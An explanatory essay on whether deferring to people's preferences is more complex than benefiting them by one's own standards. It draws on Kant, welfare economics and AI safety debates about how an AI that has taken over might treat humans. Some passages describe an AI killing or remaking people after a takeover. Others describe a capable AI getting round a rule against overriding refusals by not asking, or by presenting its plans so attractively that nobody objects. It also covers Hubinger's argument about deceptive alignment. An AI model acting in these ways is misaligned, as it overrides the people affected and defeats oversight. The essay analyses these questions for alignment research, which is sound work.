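# Whether Respecting Others' Preferences Is a More Complex Disposition Than Benefiting Them by One's Own Standards

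## How does deferring to people differ from benefiting them?

People who want to help someone can go by what that person wants or by what they themselves think would be good for the person. Moral philosophers and economists have long worked with this distinction. The debate over artificial intelligence has raised the newer question of whether deferring to people's wishes is a more complex disposition than benefiting them by one's own standards. A very powerful AI that cared about humans a little might let them live as they choose, or it might improve their lives by its own standards. Some participants argue that respect for people's wishes is the narrower and more fragile disposition, and others reply that it is simple and that ordinary people show it every day.

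In the easiest case, you are buying ice cream for a friend who likes vanilla, while you like chocolate. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, uses this example to illustrate a motive it considers part of ordinary affection. You would rather your friend got vanilla, though you would never pick it for yourself. The motive can apply even to matters that people hold sacred. A deeply monogamous person may see that some other arrangement makes a friend happy and want the friend to go on living that way. The motive also responds to changes in the friend's tastes. If your friend collects dolls, you may enjoy the thought of the collection without caring about dolls, and you would want to know if she lost interest in them.

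Deference means helping people get what they want, even when the helper (the benefactor) would choose something else for them. Own-standard beneficence means making their lives better by the benefactor's own standards. The two hardly ever conflict over ice cream, because few people think chocolate is better for human beings than vanilla. If the person being helped (the beneficiary) wants vanilla, a benefactor of either kind will buy it.

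Deferring to people conflicts with benefiting them by your own standard when you disagree with them about what is good for them. Suppose your friend refuses a medical treatment that you are sure she needs. If you defer, you accept the refusal and help her live with it. If you go by your own standard, you try to get her treated, whether by arguing with her or by hiding the pills in her food. Hiding the pills is paternalism, which means overriding or bypassing someone's choice for that person's own good. Honest argument does neither, so a benefactor can hold firm views about how others should live and still never act paternalistically.

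In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) discusses a version of this case from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in which the patient knows that the treatment would serve her overall good but refuses it because she is afraid of the pain. Wright uses it to criticize the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that AI systems should learn human objectives from what people say and do, where "objectives" means preferences over complete future lives. Wright argues that such a system might conclude that the patient "really" wants the treatment and then push her into it. A system that modelled her as Kant would, as someone who decides for herself, would first respect her refusal and then help her with the fear.

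Both systems could claim to be deferring, so the word needs clarifying. In *Value of Autonomy*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguishes two kinds of autonomy that help explain how the systems differ. A person has agential autonomy when her behaviour is a genuine action of her own, and rational autonomy when she acts on what she believes to be the weightiest reasons. The frightened patient has agential autonomy but lacks rational autonomy. A benefactor who defers to her decision leaves her alone, while one who defers to her reasons can use them to justify overruling her. A refusal on religious grounds would be a clearer test, because the patient's choice would match her reasons.

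### Kant's rule and the golden rule

The classic statement of deference as a duty is in Immanuel Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:454). Kant writes that I can benefit another person "only in accordance with his concepts of happiness", and that I do him no good by forcing a gift on him that fits my concepts instead. He exempts young children and the insane.

Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, connect this passage to Kant's view that each of us has two obligatory ends, our own perfection and other people's happiness, and that we may not exchange these for our own happiness and other people's perfection. I cannot perfect you, because your perfection consists in setting your own ends by your own idea of duty, which only you can do. They also note that Kant qualifies the duty to promote others' happiness. He leaves it to others to decide what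 belongs to their happiness, but allows me to refuse them things that I think will not make them happy, so long as they have no right to those things (6:388). I must make other people's ends my own, provided that those ends are not immoral (6:450), and I must avoid tempting others into doing what their consciences would later hold against them (6:394).

Kant's benefactor may withhold help but may not substitute a different good for the one the beneficiary has chosen. You may decline to drive your friend to the faith healer she prefers, but you may not drive her to the hospital against her will. This disposition is more complex than giving people what they want, because the rule makes exceptions for young children, the insane and immoral ends, and someone has to decide what falls under each before applying it. Even the exception for children is based on respect for people's own ends, since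 Baron and Fahmy read it as allowing parents to promote things a child does not yet endorse, such as the chance of a satisfying career, so that the child can set and pursue ends as an adult.

Following the golden rule means treating others as you would want them to treat you, which differs from treating them as they want to be treated. A chocolate lover who followed it literally would buy chocolate for everyone, including people who prefer vanilla. A defender of the rule can answer that it applies at a more general level, since you want people to buy you the flavour you like and so should buy them the flavour they like. But this answer works only for people who want others to defer to them. Someone who would want to be dragged to hospital if they ever foolishly refused treatment would, under the golden rule, do the same to a friend who refused it.

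Projecting your tastes onto other people is also a different failing from overruling theirs. Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, describe models of "ego-centric altruism", in which the decision-maker assumes that others have the same preferences as the decision-maker. They think such models suit situations where one knows little about what others want. A benefactor who projects is guessing, and will switch to vanilla on learning that the friend wants it, whereas one who applies their own standard already knows that the friend wants vanilla, or wants no treatment, and overrules the friend anyway.

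### The economists' notation

Let *x* be what the benefactor consumes, *y* the bundle of goods the beneficiary consumes, and *V*(*y*) the beneficiary's own utility from that bundle. A non-paternalistic altruist has a utility function *U*(*x*, *V*(*y*)), which rises with *V*. This benefactor cares about the bundle only through the beneficiary's own ranking of it. A paternalistic altruist has a utility function *U*(*x*, *y*) and ranks the beneficiary's bundles directly.

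Archibald and Donaldson (1976), in *Non-Paternalism and the Basic Theorems of Welfare Economics*, formally analyzed deference to other people's preferences under the name "non-paternalism". Gary Becker called it "altruism" and built much of the economics of the family on it. Pollak (1988), in *Tied Transfers and Paternalistic Preferences*, objected that parents care about what their children consume as well as how satisfied the children are. A parent may pay university fees or help a child buy a house, yet refuse to pay for a luxury car. In *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics*, Pollak (2002) renamed the two kinds of concern "deferential" and "nondeferential", partly because Becker's vocabulary makes a wife non-altruistic if she wants her husband to jog for his health when he would rather watch television.

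A small example shows how the forms differ. A benefactor has some ten-dollar notes and values each one kept at 1. A gym pass and a cinema ticket each cost ten dollars. The friend gets 1 unit of utility from a gym pass and 3 from a cinema ticket, so *V* = *g* + 3*c*, where *g* and *c* are the numbers of passes and tickets the friend gets. The benefactor's own standard reverses these weights, so *S* = 3*g* + *c*. The friend spends any gift of cash on cinema tickets. The table shows how much each ten-dollar gift is worth to three possible benefactors, who give only when that value is above 1.

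| Benefactor's utility | Gym pass | Cinema ticket | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential: *x* + ½*V* | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Own-standard: *x* + ½*S* | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mixed: *x* + ¼*V* + ½*S* | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The deferential benefactor is willing to give cash. The own-standard benefactor gives gym passes and would rather keep the money than have the friend spend it on films. They are equally generous in that both put the same weight on the friend's good as they measure it. The mixed benefactor, who gives gym passes when possible and cash otherwise, is probably the most realistic of the three. Solow describes a parent of this kind in *Paternalistic preferences, interpersonal transfers and reciprocity*, drawing on Pollak's 1988 model, in which the parent's utility depends on both the child's utility and the particular goods the child consumes. Solow gives the example of a parent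 who will pay for college but will not give the same sum to a child who might spend it on a BMW.

An observer therefore cannot always tell from a single gift which kind of benefactor gave it. If the friend happened to love the gym, all three benefactors would give gym passes. To tell them apart, the observer has to change what the friend wants and see whether the gift changes too.

*U*(*x*, *y*) covers any direct interest in what someone else consumes, whether or not the interest is for the other person's sake. A wife who wants her husband to go jogging so that she can have the television to herself has preferences of the same form as one who wants him to go because she worries about his heart. Own-standard beneficence includes only those preferences in which the benefactor ranks bundles by how good they are for the beneficiary.

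Deference has to take in the whole of *V*, so a benefactor who considers one thing the beneficiary wants but ignores what it costs them is not yet deferring. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, defines pure altruism as sympathy that agrees with the other person's own perception of their wellbeing, and shows how easy it is to miss. Alice and Bob can rent a larger apartment for an extra $250 a month. It has a study, worth $100 a month to Alice, and a lounge, worth $100 to Bob. Each is fond enough of the other to pay $50 for the other's room. These values total $300, so the apartment looks worth taking. But if they split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100, and each regrets the other's $25 loss as well as their own. The $50 figures include the other's pleasure in the room but leave out the other's share of the rent.

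### What deference takes

Deference seems to draw on the abilities to model what the other person wants, give weight to those wants, and hold back one's own judgment of what would be best.

You can model what someone wants without feeling any goodwill towards them. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* describes a despot and a servant carrying a table across a room. Even if the two hate each other, the servant has to work out which end the despot would like to take, because he may suffer if he guesses wrong. The essay's main claim is that kindness adds one component to this modelling, a liking for outcomes in which the simulated person gets what they want. People also often care about what someone wants but model it badly, as when they choose a present with love and no insight. Benefiting someone by your own standards also requires a model of them, but of a different kind. To treat a friend's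 illness, you must predict how her body will respond, but you don't need to know what she hopes for.

Holding back is harder to classify. Your friend needs you to hold back when you understand her refusal, care about it, and still think she is wrong. People evidently find this difficult, and the essay concedes that someone who cares about another's preferences will sometimes want to override them. In the notation, however, holding back is only the absence of *S*, and a benefactor that never formed opinions about how others should live would have nothing to restrain. The ability to hold back therefore makes deference more complex for humans, who have standards of their own, but perhaps not for every possible mind.

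### What "more complex" could mean

The claim that deferring to people is more complex than benefiting them by one's own standards could mean that deference takes longer to specify, is rarer among possible minds, or breaks more easily. Something can have one of these properties without the others. A telephone number is short but useless with one wrong digit, while a long novel is still readable with hundreds of misprints. Houseflies are common, even though a full description of one would be enormous.

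The standard measure of a specification's length is description length, the number of bits needed to specify something in a given language. A commenter on *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* suggests an informal test: try writing kindness as code or mathematics and see whether the result is short and still captures everything relevant. The choice of language matters a good deal, because deference has a short description in a language that already has a term for "what this person wants".

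A disposition is rare if it makes up a small share of those a process might produce. To count dispositions, we can follow Dziewulski and Woźny, who represent a decision-maker by a function that takes the other person's preferences as input and returns the preferences the decision-maker will act on. A paternalist is a constant function, which returns the same preferences whatever the other person wants. A "conformist", who adopts the other's preferences entirely, is the identity function. With three options and no ties, there are six possible rankings, and so 6⁶ = 46,656 functions from rankings to rankings. Six of them are constant and one is the identity. Perfect deference is therefore six times rarer than paternalism as a class, but just as rare as any particular form of paternalism, including one whose standard the beneficiary would welcome. An argument about rarity therefore depends on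 which comparison is meant. It also depends on how the dispositions are produced, because neither evolution nor AI training selects functions uniformly at random.

A disposition is fragile when a small error in it, or a change of circumstances, destroys most of its value. Deference seems robust to errors about particular tastes, since a benefactor who wants a friend to have what she likes also wants to hear when a guess was wrong. It seems much more fragile when the error is about what counts as wanting. Wright's imagined system makes one such error, replacing what the patient decides with what she would prefer over her whole life. Her protests don't correct it, because under its definition of wanting it is already giving her what she wants.

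## Why might deference be the harder disposition to get?

The argument that deference is rare and fragile comes mostly from people who worry about powerful AI. Its fullest discussion was a 2023 online exchange between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had written that goodwill towards all kinds of minds is a feature of human values, which other intelligent beings need not share. Christiano did not dispute this, but he objected to a related idea that he found in the writing of Soares and of the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. This was the idea that an AI able to take over the world would care so little about people that it would kill them all and use their atoms for something else.

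Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. But an AI that controlled the resources of many galaxies could look after everyone on Earth with a tiny share of them, so the two men were arguing about very small amounts of concern.

### A millionth and a trillionth

Christiano used "kindness" to mean a willingness to help weak agents get what they want, and he measured it by the share of its resources that an agent would spend on this. His example of cows shows that he was describing deference. Someone who merely likes having cows around might be happier with an improved, cow-shaped replacement. Christiano thinks people also care a little about real cows getting what they want, and try not to do anything to them that the cows would find crazy or perverse if they understood it. People do kill cows, but only when it serves some other purpose. He thinks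 humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist.

Christiano took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He estimated that humans, the one intelligent species we can observe, are at least a million times kinder than that. A single case is weak evidence, but he trusted it more than guesses about what minds in general are like. Soares later put his understanding of this reasoning into numbers. Having seen kindness arise once, we might start with around a 50% chance that it would arise again. Evidence that human kindness owed a lot to accidents of human history might lower that to 10%, but not to 0.1%.

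He also argued that a mind with many unrelated preferences has many chances to include a kind one. If a mind has *N* independent preferences, each with probability *p* of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a thousand preferences, that chance is 63% if *p* is one in a thousand, but only 0.1% if *p* is one in a million. Having many preferences raises the chance, but it still depends a lot on *p*, and Soares in effect replied that *p* is tiny for any kindness that people would welcome.

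Christiano argued that any species that builds a powerful AI will want to know whether the AI will be kind to it, whatever the species itself is like. This was his answer to an obvious objection, that humans ask about kindness only because they happen to be kind, and so have picked the trait after seeing it in themselves. The objection would hold if humans had asked whether AIs would enjoy art, because they would be asking only because they enjoy it themselves. One participant pointed out that, on this reading, Christiano's argument does not require kindness to be simple, only that humans did not pick the question to suit themselves.

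A different difficulty with the cows is that people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them, as a commenter objected when others later reopened the debate. A weak preference for treating animals kindly does them little good if a stronger preference conflicts with it.

### What counts as satisfying a preference?

Soares called Christiano's trait "pseudokindness" because he thought the word "kindness" had too many other associations. He granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubted that an AI with some concern for people's preferences would satisfy them that way.

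An AI could interpret respect for people's preferences in several ways. It might grant wishes, in which case only the most careful people would avoid destroying themselves. It might go by what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or opinions they have never thought through. Soares points out that babies do not ask to grow up, so an AI that satisfied only a baby's present preferences might keep it a baby. The reading he thinks people need is close to their extrapolated volition, meaning what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He accepts that a very capable AI could work out what this is, but sees no reason why it should care about that reading rather than one of the others.

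He also denied that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. Soares might spend five dollars to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if the same money could instead satisfy them in a way that eventually led them to rise above their condition and learn the meaning of friendship. He guessed that humans who met a young alien civilization would teach it friendship before they would grant its wishes. In his view, humans who help others tend to "thumb the scales" towards what they value. If he is right, the only intelligent species we know of helps others by its own standards, with some deference mixed in, and Christiano's single observation no longer supports his conclusion.

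The fish example also shows why a benefactor might not defer to people's preferences even if doing so took only a trillionth of its resources. If using that trillionth slightly differently would produce something the benefactor likes better, it will do that instead. Soares was not certain of any of this, and was unsure whether he would put his confidence above 90%.

### Asking first

Christiano disagreed with Soares about how ordinary people help. He answered that they try another plan if the creatures they are trying to help strongly dislike the first one. He allowed that some utilitarians, who aim to produce as much welfare as possible, might press on with help that the recipients considered as bad as murder, but he thought most people would ask the recipients and stop if they objected. He imagined two members of a weaker species debating what humans would do on arrival. One hopes that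 humans will let everyone get on with their lives, and the other is sure that they will impose some transformation as bad as death. Christiano thought the first had the better case. He argued that people who try to respect someone's preferences usually bring in ideas of autonomy and self-determination, and that they can avoid killing everyone without working out anybody's extrapolated volition.

Never choosing the option a beneficiary likes least requires much less of a benefactor than perfect deference does. Suppose the benefactor must choose one of three options for someone who might rank them in any of the six possible orders. A complete policy names a choice for each order, so there are 3⁶ = 729 policies. Only one of them always gives the beneficiary their favourite, but 2⁶ = 64 never give them their least favourite. The three policies that choose the same option whatever the ranking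 fail even this weaker test, because each option comes last in some rankings. These counts are not probabilities, but they show that a benefactor can respect refusals without being fully deferential. For example, one of the 64 policies is to choose what the benefactor thinks best, or their second choice if the beneficiary likes the first least. Christiano's ordinary helper may be like this, acting on their own standard but accepting a veto.

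Soares replied that a veto would not be enough. He worried less about creatures that hated the proposed help than about creatures with inconsistent preferences, who might approve each step of a long series and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He compared them to teenagers who suddenly get the power to commit permanently to their foolish philosophies. Humans could ruin aliens while granting their every request, by giving them power before they had the wisdom to use it.

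Another participant asked why humans who feared doing this would not just leave the aliens alone. Vladimir Nesov suggested strict non-intervention as a first approximation to the kindness people want. Kant also allowed a benefactor to decline to help, but not to substitute a different good. Non-intervention seems much easier to specify than extrapolated volition, but it still requires the benefactor to stay out of the way, so an AI that is turning the solar system into machinery would have to work around the Earth.

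### Where Soares moved

By the end, Soares gave somewhat more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He thought it plausible that whatever process forms an AI's drives commonly produces preferences about existing agents, and that this supported a chance of at least 1 in 1,000. Such an AI would be closer to own-standard beneficence than to deference, though it might remake people to suit its tastes without any thought for their good.

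Soares also saw the crux as whether the human way of caring about others' preferences is simple or natural, as Christiano seemed to believe. Soares could accept this about granting all of someone's wishes within a budget. He was much more doubtful about doing right by someone in an intuitively reasonable way, which seemed to him to hide most of the complexity. If he is right, granting wishes is a simple but dangerous form of deference, and a safe form would have to be more complicated.

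Later estimates suggest that even slight concern for people could be enough for an AI to keep them alive. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in 2025 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth. He thought it perhaps 85% likely that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, although he included motives that come from trading with other powerful agents who care about humans.

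These figures are about survival, and an AI could keep people alive in a shelter without deferring to them about anything else. But Greenblatt's definition of death includes the worst kinds of warping, because he counts people as dead if the AI changes them without their informed consent in a way they would consider as bad as death. He estimated about an 8% chance that an active wish to kill or remake people would cause mass deaths. A commenter was far more pessimistic and gave about a 1% chance that training would leave an AI with enough concern for humans to spare them. The commenter expected most AIs that picked up some human-related goal to prefer crude simulated people who praised the AI all day. Neither had data to support these estimates.

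### The 2025 list

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in 2025 in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the right kind of caring a narrow target, meaning that the disposition is rare. For the sake of argument, they suppose that an AI picks up a faint preference for every concept in its training data, including "free people getting what they want", and devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to that one. The table lists the ways they imagine an AI honouring that preference and what goes wrong in each.

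| What the AI does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Grants any wish within a small budget, with no safeguards | Someone wishes for humanity's destruction |
| Keeps people apart and grants each of them limited wishes | All but the most cautious ruin their minds or lives |
| Builds a small world that fulfils every apparent preference | It fulfils spite and vengeance along with love |
| Governs by the values of the 2020s | People grow wiser and the rules do not change |
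| Lets humanity develop but steers it | People become what the AI prefers |
| Counts nearly all living things as people | It builds a paradise for nematode worms |
| Copies human brains into a computer and leaves them alone | Whoever masters the system first rules it permanently |

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and do not expect a real AI to get as far as any of them. They think building an AI that cares in the right way is possible in principle but far beyond current methods. They suggest it could perhaps be done by aiming the AI at whatever people are trying to achieve, without listing their wants.

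Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI's other preferences would distort any small preference it had. They compare the AI to human conservationists. Many people want to preserve nature, but if they had complete control over it, they would probably make some changes. They might get rid of the parasites that eat animals alive, or at least give the animals an anaesthetic. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans would like the results.

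### Does the argument single out deference?

We can repeat this exercise for own-standard beneficence by replacing "free people getting what they want" with "people living good lives". An AI with this preference might keep everyone in perfect health in padded rooms, or drug them into permanent cheerfulness. It might enforce the 2020s idea of a good life forever, and it could still decide that nematodes count as people. It would avoid the problem of foolish wishes by not granting them, but nothing people said or did could correct its idea of a good life. There is no obvious reason to expect this list to be shorter than the one Yudkowsky and Soares give.

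The length of either list therefore shows only that the version people would welcome is narrow. The 2023 exchange can give a different impression because Soares asks for a demanding form of deference, an AI that satisfies preferences in the right way, and contrasts it with an undemanding form of own-standard beneficence, an AI that cares about people in some way of its own. Both dispositions are rare if only a good version counts, but both may be fairly common if any version does. Soares himself found it more believable that many minds would care about satisfying preferences "in some sense".

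Oliver Habryka, who argued alongside Soares in 2023, raised a worry that also applies to both dispositions. He expected that after long reflection he would no longer give special weight to creatures merely because they already existed, and might prefer some ideal of a rat to the rats now alive. He compared this to how people stopped providing for sky gods once they no longer believed in them. Christiano replied that few people think so impartially, and that he did not expect humanity to give up 99% of its kindness to existing creatures on reflection. If Habryka is right about AIs, an AI would eventually stop helping existing people, whether it had started out respecting their preferences or benefiting them by its own standards.

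The claim about distortion does single out deference, as some algebra shows. Suppose the AI is a mixed benefactor that ranks what happens to people by *aV* + *bS*, where *V* is again the people's own utility, *S* is the AI's standard, and *a* and *b* are the weights. If the AI passes over the outcome that people want most, its weighted gain on *S* must be at least as large as the weighted loss on *V*. So the loss on *V* is at most *b*/*a* times the gain on *S*. If *b* is a hundredth of *a*, people lose at most 0.02 units of *V* when the AI gains 2 units on *S*. If *b* is a hundred times *a*, the limit is 200 units, which is too high to protect them.

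What matters here is how much the AI's preference for deference weighs relative to its own views about how people should live, so both could be a trillionth of everything it cares about. A weak preference for deference prevails if those views are weaker. Christiano allowed for something like this, since his 50% included AIs with other preferences about humans that outweighed their kindness. Own-standard beneficence can't be outweighed in this way, because any further view the AI holds about how people should live becomes part of its standard, and it goes on benefiting them by that standard whether or not they like the result.

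How much this matters depends on how strong a benefactor's own views usually are compared with its deference. Soares and Christiano both rely on intuitions about imaginary cases. Soares's fish and aliens suggest that humans' own views are strong, while Christiano's ordinary helpers suggest that those views give way when someone refuses help.

Fragility, by contrast, may be a bigger problem for own-standard beneficence. The usual argument is that two measures of value can agree in everyday cases but diverge when something searches an enormous range of possibilities for the one that scores highest on one of them. Yudkowsky's example is a future shaped by all human values except the dislike of boredom, in which people might repeat a single perfect experience forever. Joe Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be content with such a future. If small differences in values are fatal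 under extreme optimization, then humans who differ slightly about what makes pleasure valuable would ruin the world for one another. A benefactor that remade your life by its own standard would then need a standard almost identical to yours.

A benefactor that deferred to you could have quite different tastes from yours and still leave you well off. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith therefore lists value systems that care how things go by other people's standards among the exceptions to fragility. But he has some sympathy with the reply that this niceness is a narrow target, and that an AI pursuing it very hard would have to get it almost exactly right.

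### Leaving people alone

In another essay, on niceness, Carlsmith describes a less demanding way to respect preferences. He thinks nice people give other agents' preferences some intrinsic weight, so the fact that aliens do not want to die is itself a reason not to kill them. Nice people also help others in the ways those others want when this requires little sacrifice. He does not think nice people should try to satisfy every preference, because some people are sadists. He relies largely on boundaries, which mark off what is each person's own business.

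Carlsmith imagines a group of humans whose great passion is making paperclips. They obey the law, treat their neighbours well and store the paperclips in their garages. He says a liberal society would leave them alone, as it leaves alone people who collect stamps or watch bad television, even if some people think their lives are wasted and a utilitarian might want to put their resources to better use. He calls a wish to control what others do within their own sphere a "meddling preference". A benefactor without meddling preferences has little need to work out anyone's extrapolated volition, because it mostly lets people run their own lives.

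This supports Christiano's picture of the ordinary helper and partly answers Soares's example, since a nice visitor could let the aliens develop without teaching them friendship. But deference still isn't simple, because someone has to decide where each person's sphere ends, which Carlsmith admits is hard. For example, parents have authority over their children but may not abuse them, and wild animals may or may not have a claim to their territory. Carlsmith does not suggest that many other kinds of agents would arrive at the same boundaries, and an AI that drew them differently might consider the Earth its own.

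### When small errors matter

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith questions whether a small error in an AI's motives must be fatal. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that the error would be fatal if the AI had a long-term goal and optimized the world for it very hard. But he thinks motives that rule out certain actions can tolerate more error. For example, recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar photograph takes a less exact idea of a cat than producing the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers represent cats somewhat differently from the way humans do, but they still sort most photographs correctly.

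He makes the same point with an invented trait called "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout an AI's training but differs from it in some other cases. An AI that valued schmonesty might still refuse to lie whenever it mattered. Two honest people can disagree about whether some strange case counts as a lie, and you could trust either of them with your money. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining actions for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action.

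Deference can be either a goal or a filter. An AI that tried to maximize the satisfaction of human preferences would search for the outcome that scored highest on its own definition of a preference, and a slight error in that definition could produce one of the worlds in the table. An AI that ruled out doing things to people against their will would only need to recognize a refusal in the situations it met. Soares's wish-granting AI is like the first, while Christiano's ordinary helper is much closer to the second. Carlsmith observes that nobody has yet given a careful argument that slightly wrong filters lead to disaster, as people have for slightly wrong goals.

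He was writing about corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let the people responsible for it correct it or shut it down, and especially about AIs that people can still test and restrain. Soares and Christiano were discussing an AI that had already taken over. A filter is more likely to fail there, because the AI's other goals give it reasons to look for a way around it. Carlsmith calls this problem "nearest unblocked neighbor". If a rule forbids one harmful method, a capable AI may find a similar one that the rule does not cover. For example, an AI that would never override a refusal might avoid asking, or might describe its plans so attractively that nobody refused.

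## Is pointing at someone's values simpler than writing down a standard?

Soares accepted that a very capable AI could work out what people would want, and doubted only that it would care. If an AI can work this out, its goal doesn't need to contain all the details of people's wishes, because they are already in its world model, its internal picture of how the world works, including how other people behave. The goal can instead be a pointer, which refers to something in that picture, such as "what this person wants", without spelling out its content. The description length of a goal therefore depends on what the agent already knows. For example, "Meet me at my house" is enough for a friend, but a stranger would also need the address.

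### A thousand people and eight options

Suppose a benefactor has to give each of 1,000 people one of eight options, and their favourites follow no pattern. Naming one of eight options takes 3 bits, since 2³ = 8, so listing everyone's favourite takes 3,000 bits. The benefactor's own standard might be "option 5 for everyone", which takes about 3 bits. The pointer is "give each person the option the world model predicts they would choose". Its length depends on how the world model stores its predictions, but not on the number of people. Assume it is 50 bits.

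| Goal | Bits for 1,000 people | Bits for 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of what each person wants | 3,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Pointer to what each person wants | 50 | 50 |
| Own standard: option 5 for everyone | 3 | 3 |
| Own standard: an option for each of 100 groups | 300 | 300 |

The last row describes a benefactor with more detailed views, who assigns options by age, health and occupation. With 100 groups, this standard takes 300 bits to write down, six times as many as the pointer, not counting the bits needed to define the groups. In this example, deference is more complex than the crudest of the benefactors' own standards but simpler than this more detailed one.

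Whether the pointer is shorter also depends on how much people's preferences differ. If nearly everyone wants option 5, the benefactor can keep its simple standard and add exceptions. Each exception takes about 13 bits, ten to pick out one person in a thousand and three to name the option. The standard with three exceptions takes 42 bits, which is less than the pointer takes, but a fourth exception brings it to 55, which is more.

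Statisticians make a similar trade-off when they choose a model for some data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) sets out a two-part form in which the total length is *L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*), the bits for the model plus the bits needed to describe the data given the model. Which goal gives the shortest adequate description depends on whose choices the AI learns from. If the data are the people's own favourites, the pointer takes 50 bits and leaves nothing unexplained, while "option 5 for everyone" takes 3 bits and leaves all 3,000 bits of the data to explain. If the data come from a trainer who gives everyone option 5, the standard explains everything in 3 bits and the pointer predicts the wrong gifts.

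"What people want" has many readings, but specifying one adds few bits. Five yes/no questions, such as whether spiteful wishes count, give 32 different pointers, so answering all five adds 5 bits and brings the pointer's length to 55 bits. Those 5 bits are equivalent to one chance in 32 of picking the right pointer at random, though the odds sound like a bigger obstacle. Choosing among the seven bad outcomes that Yudkowsky and Soares imagined and one good one would take 3 bits.

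Whether the AI's training supplies those bits matters more. Five examples could be enough, if each one tested a different question and the two answers to that question led to different actions. Without such examples, an AI could please its trainers with any of the 32 pointers.

The example also assumes that the world model already predicts everyone's choices. A benefactor that had never modelled people would also need a predictor, which could be far more complex than the list. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) treats finding out what people want as one of three separate problems, along with deciding what the target should be and dealing with a target that changes. The pointer has an advantage when tastes change, at least if the benefactor didn't change them itself. It follows the updated predictions, whereas someone has to rewrite the list.

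Description length also doesn't measure how much harm a wrong bit does. If the list is wrong about one person, that person gets the wrong option, but a list that assigns values to states of the whole world can fail much more badly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that controls two railway switches, with four possible combinations of settings. People value three of these at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which two trains crash, at 0. The AI agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1.0, so if it optimizes hard enough it will crash the trains.

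A theorem shows that if people value some states more than others but consider none perfect, a catastrophic error is possible whenever the AI's values may be wrong about even one state. With 20 switches, there are more than a million states to get right. The theorem doesn't show that such an error is likely. It applies to any goal that assigns values to states, however short its description, so a misread pointer could be just as dangerous as a list with a mistake in it.

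### Internalized goals and pointing goals

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger made an early comparison of this kind. He imagined an AI model as having three parts: a world model, an objective, and an optimizer that searches for ways to achieve it. He argued that any model that does its job well needs roughly the same world model and optimizer, so the difference in complexity comes mostly from the objective. A model that has internalized people's values must have all of them in its objective, while a model that points at those values needs only the simplest pointer that leads to them.

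Hubinger illustrated the difference with an analogy from his colleague Buck Shlegeris. In Christian belief, Jesus wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to follow the Bible and studies it to learn how. Hubinger thought there was essentially one way to be like Jesus but several ways to be like Luther, because different copies of the Bible would work equally well.

The internalized goal corresponds to the 3,000-bit list. It is an unusual case of own-standard beneficence because the benefactor's standard happens to match what everyone wants. A standard can be very short if the benefactor doesn't care whether people like the result. But if the standard has to suit each person, and their tastes follow no pattern, it must be as long as the list.

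A pointer is simpler than a written standard but can fix on the wrong thing. Hubinger compared an AI with such a pointer to a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. This usually works, but a duckling that hatches in front of a human will follow the human. Learning more about ducks doesn't help, because the duckling never cared about its mother as such. An AI might similarly fix on whatever one particular person tells it, or on whoever sits in a certain chair. Hubinger expected that correcting such a pointer would need many training steps, so the right pointer may take much more training than the simplest one.

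Robert Kirk, commenting on the talk, doubted that an internalized goal had to be so complex. He expected the objective and the world model to use the same concepts, so that the objective could refer to a concept without copying out its content. This also makes a benefactor's own standards simpler to specify. A benefactor that wants people to be healthy can refer to its concept of health instead of storing a medical textbook in its goal. If Kirk is right, we are comparing two pointers, "what she wants" and "what is good for her", and neither is obviously longer.

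Hubinger's argument depended partly on counting the possible models of each kind. *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general form of such arguments: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would lead us to expect neural networks to memorize their training data and fail on anything new. Far more possible networks do that than generalize well, yet trained networks usually generalize. They also doubted the assumption in Hubinger's three-part picture that an AI has an inner goal separate from its behaviour.

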